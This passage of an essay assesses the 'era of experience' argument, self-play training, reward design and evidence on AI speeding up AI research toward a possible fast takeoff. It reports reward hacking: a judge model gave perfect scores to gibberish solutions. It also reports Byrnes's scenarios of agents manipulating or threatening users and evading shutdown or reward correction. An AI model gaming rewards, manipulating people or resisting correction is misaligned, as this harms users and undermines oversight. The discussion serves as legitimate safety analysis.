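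Silver and Sutton mostly emphasize the reward, but these failures suggest that choosing the tasks matters just as much. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, found that a strict rule about which self-written tasks could enter training kept it stable under every reward they tested, even one based on the model agreeing with itself. Without such a rule, none of the rewards kept training stable. In Go, the rules determine both the tasks and the reward, because they fix which positions can arise and who wins. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also attributes the collapse to a difference between games and language, which has nothing comparable to a game's rules for verifying a question.

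Some systems have kept improving for as long as their developers ran them. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a model's score on questions about images rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five. But R-Zero also seemed to be improving after three rounds, so five rounds are weak evidence that a system can keep improving indefinitely. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching, most of the improvement came early, and later results varied with model size.

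Silver and Sutton's point about fixed data therefore holds up fairly well, but these experiments don't show that a model's own experience will automatically provide a better curriculum. In the most successful cases, people or stronger models still helped choose what the model practised.

### Where the reward comes from

Many developers use a language model as a judge when no program can check the answer. Karpathy gave Patel an example of how this can fail. A model was learning to solve mathematics problems, with another model grading its solutions, when its reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The judge was giving full marks to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which made it look as though the model had mastered the subject.

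The judge had not been trained on anything like this, so its score was essentially arbitrary. A developer could retrain the judge to give "dhdhdhdh" a zero, but Karpathy expected the new judge to have other weaknesses of the same kind. He thought training against a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

This is worse than the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe, where the model would improve until the judge could no longer recognise further progress. Here the solutions became nonsense while the score went up. A grounded reward would remove the ceiling, but a model can exploit measurements too.

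Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make reinforcement learning agents safe, makes this objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will learn from experience, but he thinks their plan for controlling it would fail. If the reward depends on a fitness tracker's step count, an agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, a capable agent could threaten or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction.

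Byrnes thinks the two-level reward doesn't solve this because it only chooses among combinations of signals, a set of options he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". A better way of choosing doesn't help if a powerful agent would be dangerous whichever combination it maximised.

Silver and Sutton answer that the reward need not be right the first time. If an agent told to make as many paperclips as possible started to cause concern, they argue, people's reactions would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system, and they acknowledge that it does not guarantee perfect alignment. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver also said that the problem needs an enormous amount of research.

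Byrnes accepts that this sort of correction works on current systems. Developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. But the method requires the agent to let them make these changes. An agent good enough at planning would foresee that people might switch it off or change its reward, and would plan around this as it would any other obstacle, perhaps by hiding what it was trying to do.

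The disagreement is therefore over whether people would notice a bad reward and fix it before the agent could stop them. AlphaGo's success is little evidence either way, because winning at Go was exactly what DeepMind wanted from the program, and placing stones gave it no way to interfere with the people training it. Neither Byrnes nor Silver and Sutton have demonstrated their claims about future agents, and Silver and Sutton's paper never specifies a reward in enough detail for anyone to test it against Byrnes's examples.

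For many ordinary tasks, the more immediate difficulty is getting a useful reward at all. A user can say whether they liked an essay, but that is a poor measure of whether its argument is sound. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and the solver. However, the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that the judge's competence limits rewards of this kind.

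The difference shows in AI products. In April 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a post, which his blog attributes to Karpathy, describing how OpenAI's best coding model could spend an hour coherently restructuring an entire code base. The post attributed such progress partly to clear rewards, such as whether the code passes its tests, and noted that writing is much harder to judge. It added that companies assign more people to coding because it is worth more to business customers. The gap between coding and writing fits Silver and Sutton's account of rewards, but some of it may reflect this difference in staffing.

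### Going beyond human mathematics

Silver and Sutton expect experience to take AI beyond what people know, and AlphaProof is their main evidence from mathematics. It solved the hardest problem of the 2024 Olympiad, which only five human contestants solved. They also say it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

Its training seems to have done more than make existing abilities reliable. On past Olympiad problems, the final network solved about 30% with only 300 search steps per problem. Hubert and colleagues found that versions from earlier in training could not reach that level even with far more search. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in small language models, where the base model caught up with the trained one when given enough attempts.

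Still, whoever sets an Olympiad problem already knows a solution, so solving one shows skill but is not a discovery. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed library of known concepts, while research mathematics also requires new ones. A proof checker only verifies that proofs are correct, and Hubert and colleagues leave open how a system could learn to judge whether a new concept is worth having.

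AlphaProof also builds on human mathematics, so it supports the comparison with the original AlphaGo but doesn't show that systems can do without human data. The counterpart of AlphaGo Zero would be a system that developed mathematics from axioms alone. Bailey and colleagues mention a 2024 project by Poesia and colleagues that takes this approach.

### Is human text a dead end?

Sutton would go further than reducing the amount of human data. In September 2025 he argued on Patel's podcast that language models are a dead end. The following month, Patel put Sutton's case to another guest, Karpathy, saying that animals have to make sense of the world without any labels or even a language, and that a general AI should be able to do the same with whatever it sees and hears.

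Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of being born, which is too soon to have learned by trial and error, so the ability must come from evolution. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train a model to imitate text from the internet instead, a stage Karpathy called "crappy evolution". This gives the model enough knowledge and skill for reinforcement learning to work.

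He had tried the alternative himself in an early OpenAI project, where he worked on agents that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. Without a language model to start from, they pressed keys and clicked more or less at random and almost never earned a reward. Later developers had more success by building such agents on top of language models.

Patel objected that evolution mostly passes on a way of learning rather than knowledge. The human genome holds about three gigabytes of information, far too little to specify every connection in the brain. Karpathy answered that training on text gives a model both facts and general methods for solving problems and learning from examples in its prompt.

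He partly agreed with Sutton about the facts that models learn from human text. He suspected that this knowledge was holding models back by making them rely too much on what is already on the internet. He wanted researchers to find a way to remove much of it while keeping what he called the "cognitive core", the ability to think through a problem. A model would still have needed human text to develop that core.

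## What the analogy implies for a fast takeoff

A *fast takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI in a short time, such as days to months. In a day and a half, AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to overtaking the program that beat Lee Sedol. This looks like a small example of a fast takeoff, but AlphaGo Zero only got better at playing Go, not at designing Go programs. If AI systems could improve at AI research that quickly, people would have very little time to react.

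### Two loops

In AlphaGo Zero's training loop, a fixed algorithm improved a policy against a fixed reward. DeepMind's researchers chose the search rule, the size of the network and the way training adjusted the weights beforehand, and nothing that happened during the 40-day run changed them.

In a research loop, the algorithm itself changes. Someone proposes a better training method, tests it and uses it to train the next system. If AI does this work, and each new system does it better than the last, the result is *recursive self-improvement*. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the term strictly, requiring an AI system to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic adds that "We are not there yet".

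Go programs also improved through a research loop, but people ran it. DeepMind's staff got from the first AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero in about two years, partly by simplifying the design. Later, David Wu built KataGo, an open-source program that reached superhuman strength with a few percent of the compute earlier self-play programs had needed. AlphaGo Zero could not have suggested any of Wu's changes, however well it played Go.

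Gains from a training loop also tend to level off. AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, but even a larger network took 40 days to finish 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. A takeoff requires something that keeps finding better algorithms as the gains from each one run out.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2017

AlphaGo Zero revived an older debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed about "foom", a nickname for an AI system suddenly outgrowing everyone else. Hanson expected many companies to advance AI, each contributing specialised parts and knowledge of particular fields.

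In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side of the debate. It discarded the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries, and played better without it. One company had built it from a simple design, without a market of suppliers. In two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Since no AI had been improving its own design, Yudkowsky concluded that abilities can jump even without recursive self-improvement. He granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

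Hanson replied that the issue was whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Programmers have long had simple tools that outperform people at one task, such as sorting a list, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another of these. He argued that most problems need complicated combinations of tools, so finding one more would not let a team take off. He thought the best evidence would be the eventual complexity of broadly capable AI systems.

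Yudkowsky has done better on that test. Language models are broadly capable, and developers build them by repeating one fairly simple network design many times, training it on text, and then applying reinforcement learning, which also uses a simple rule. Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress now looks much too long.

Hanson was closer to the truth about accumulated human knowledge, which language models need and AlphaGo Zero did not. So far, he has also been right that no single project would leave all the others behind. DeepSeek published its training method, and similar methods were standard within about a year. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, sees the leading work consolidating in two or perhaps three companies, which is more concentrated than Hanson's picture but still not a single winner.

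### How much AI speeds up AI research

By 2026 AI was doing part of the work in the research loop. The most detailed public evidence is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

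METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

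METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but considers this share substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled and the share was 80%, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident, however, that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

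Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are especially relevant to a takeoff. Even people who saw it may disagree about what it shows, since much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR.

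AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR measured the rise of an index. Gaining twice as many points a year doesn't necessarily make a model twice as useful, or twice as good at research.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures of capability. The best fit used separate trends for ordinary models and for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. People invented that approach, so this acceleration resembles the one DeepMind got by adding self-play to imitation. Reasoning models probably can't explain all of METR's result, though, because DeepSeek-R1 and others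 had already appeared during METR's baseline period.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) uses a measure closer to daily work. It estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing *inference* code, which runs finished models. These rates also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents, and that may change as researchers learn what agents do well.

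A third measure is METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon measures how large a job a model can do alone, but it doesn't show whether people or AI made the model better.

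None of these results shows a self-sustaining loop. If AI doubled the speed of research once and the speed then stayed the same, ten years of progress would take five, which would be a large change but not a fast takeoff. People also still direct the work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, while people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

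### Does AI research have a score?

To get from AlphaGo Zero to a fast takeoff, an argument needs roughly four further premises:

1. AI research has a reward that is cheap to check.
2. What a model learns on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to check.
3. Computing power and the time needed for experiments don't hold research back.
4. Each improvement makes the next one no harder to find.

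Parts of AI research clearly do have a reward that is easy to measure. In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, in which AI agents run their own experiments on graphics processors to lower a model's test *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is a single number that a program can calculate, so an agent can try a change, see whether the number falls and try again. Lambert agrees that agents will be useful for this kind of work, and adds that the tasks developers use for reinforcement learning can often also be used to test the resulting model.

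He objects that a lower loss doesn't reliably make a model more useful to people. Researchers also have to improve many things at once, and he thinks the best of them stand out for their ability to make several ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. An agent that optimizes a single metric may improve it without doing most of this work.

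Testing a new training method also takes far more computing than playing a game of Go. AlphaGo Zero could finish a game and get the result in a minute or two. A training method that looks good on a small model may fail on a large one, and the only sure test is to train the large one, which developers can't do millions of times.

OpenAI's figures suggest that having a score isn't enough either. Agents usually failed at inference code, even though it's fairly easy to test for correct output and speed, but they usually succeeded at monitoring a training run, which takes some judgement.

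The second premise matters because research includes decisions that no program can score quickly, such as which question to work on. In his May 2026 interview with Patel, Jang said agents were good at running experiments but poor at choosing which ones were worth running. METR's November update included tasks that are hard to score quickly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

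The failure to design evaluations is especially relevant because models eventually master the tests they have, so a research loop without people would need to keep inventing new ones that measure something worth improving. The self-play experiments had a similar problem when the language models began to write useless questions.

Still, this may be only a lag, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the host asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason the world might not have superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a future in which models excel at everything people turn into a benchmark or a training task, but their skill never fully transfers to real work. Millidge thought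 this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some transfer in practice.

### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

Speeding up one part of research has a limited effect if the other parts stay slow. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it 100 times faster. Work that took 100 days now takes 60.4, so the team is only about 1.7 times as fast. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, made this point to Patel. A model may write far more code than a person, but researchers don't become 100 times more productive, because they still lose time wherever the model has worse judgement or can't check itself well enough.

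The usual reply is that AI researchers could be copied. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, described the view that once an agent is even 0.1% better than every human researcher, running hundreds of thousands or millions of copies would outweigh every other bottleneck. He questioned how close today's methods can get to the best learner that could run on a chip. The copies would also need computing power both to think and to run experiments, so a million of them sharing one data centre may spend much of their time waiting. Lambert expects more agents and more compute to bring more repetition.

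Silver and Sutton point to a different limit, which is that an agent learning from the physical world has to wait for things to happen. A new drug, for example, still needs trials that can't be finished overnight. They suggest that this wait may act as a "natural brake" on the pace of AI self-improvement. The brake is weaker for AI research than for medicine, because most AI experiments run on computers. It would slow a takeoff only if AI needs long experience of the physical world to become much more capable. People who accept Silver and Sutton's general argument have more reason to think it does than people who expect progress to come mostly from mathematics and code.

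The evidence from Anthropic somewhat supports the other side. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) finds this conclusion convincing, but notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. OpenAI is more cautious about its own research. It wrote in September that many potential bottlenecks would probably make overall progress slower than the growth in code and experiments.

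The premise that improvements get no harder to find is stronger than a takeoff requires. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research and the first generation takes 12 months. What happens next depends on how much more work each generation needs than the one before:

| Work needed for each new generation | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
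| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

In the top row, the times add up to no more than 24 months, no matter how many generations follow. That would be a fast takeoff if nothing else slowed progress. In the second row, progress still accelerates, but the limit on the total time is 48 months. When the work doubles with each generation, progress stays steady even though AI does more and more of the research. So the outcome depends on whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it.

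Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to developing their successors but friction makes the trend closer to a straight line than an exponential. He quotes an argument by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen about a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next more difficult. The evidence given for this is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. That is weak evidence about AI, since patenting depends on law and business as well as on how hard inventions are to find. Lambert gives better evidence when he describes how building models requires more and more parts to work together.

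Karpathy also expects continuity, for a different reason. In October 2025 he told Patel that recursive self-improvement was "business as usual", because engineers have used computers to build better computers for decades. Compilers, for example, took over the work of writing machine instructions. Large inventions such as the computer don't show up as sudden jumps in economic growth, and he expected AI to be similar. METR's estimate concerns benchmark scores at one company, not the economy, so it doesn't refute this. But people remained in charge of every earlier step, including deciding what program to write next, so the historical pattern is weak evidence about what would happen if AI took over those decisions too.

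Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the simplest version of the opposite forecast, which is that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause.

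These forecasts depend on whether the condition in Cotra's extrapolation holds. A single estimate that research is going twice as fast can't show whether the speed-up is compounding, but repeated measurements could. If AI's contribution keeps growing while compute grows at its usual rate, Lambert's straight-line forecast will become hard to defend. If the speed-up settles near a factor of two, the models will have become very good research tools without starting a takeoff.
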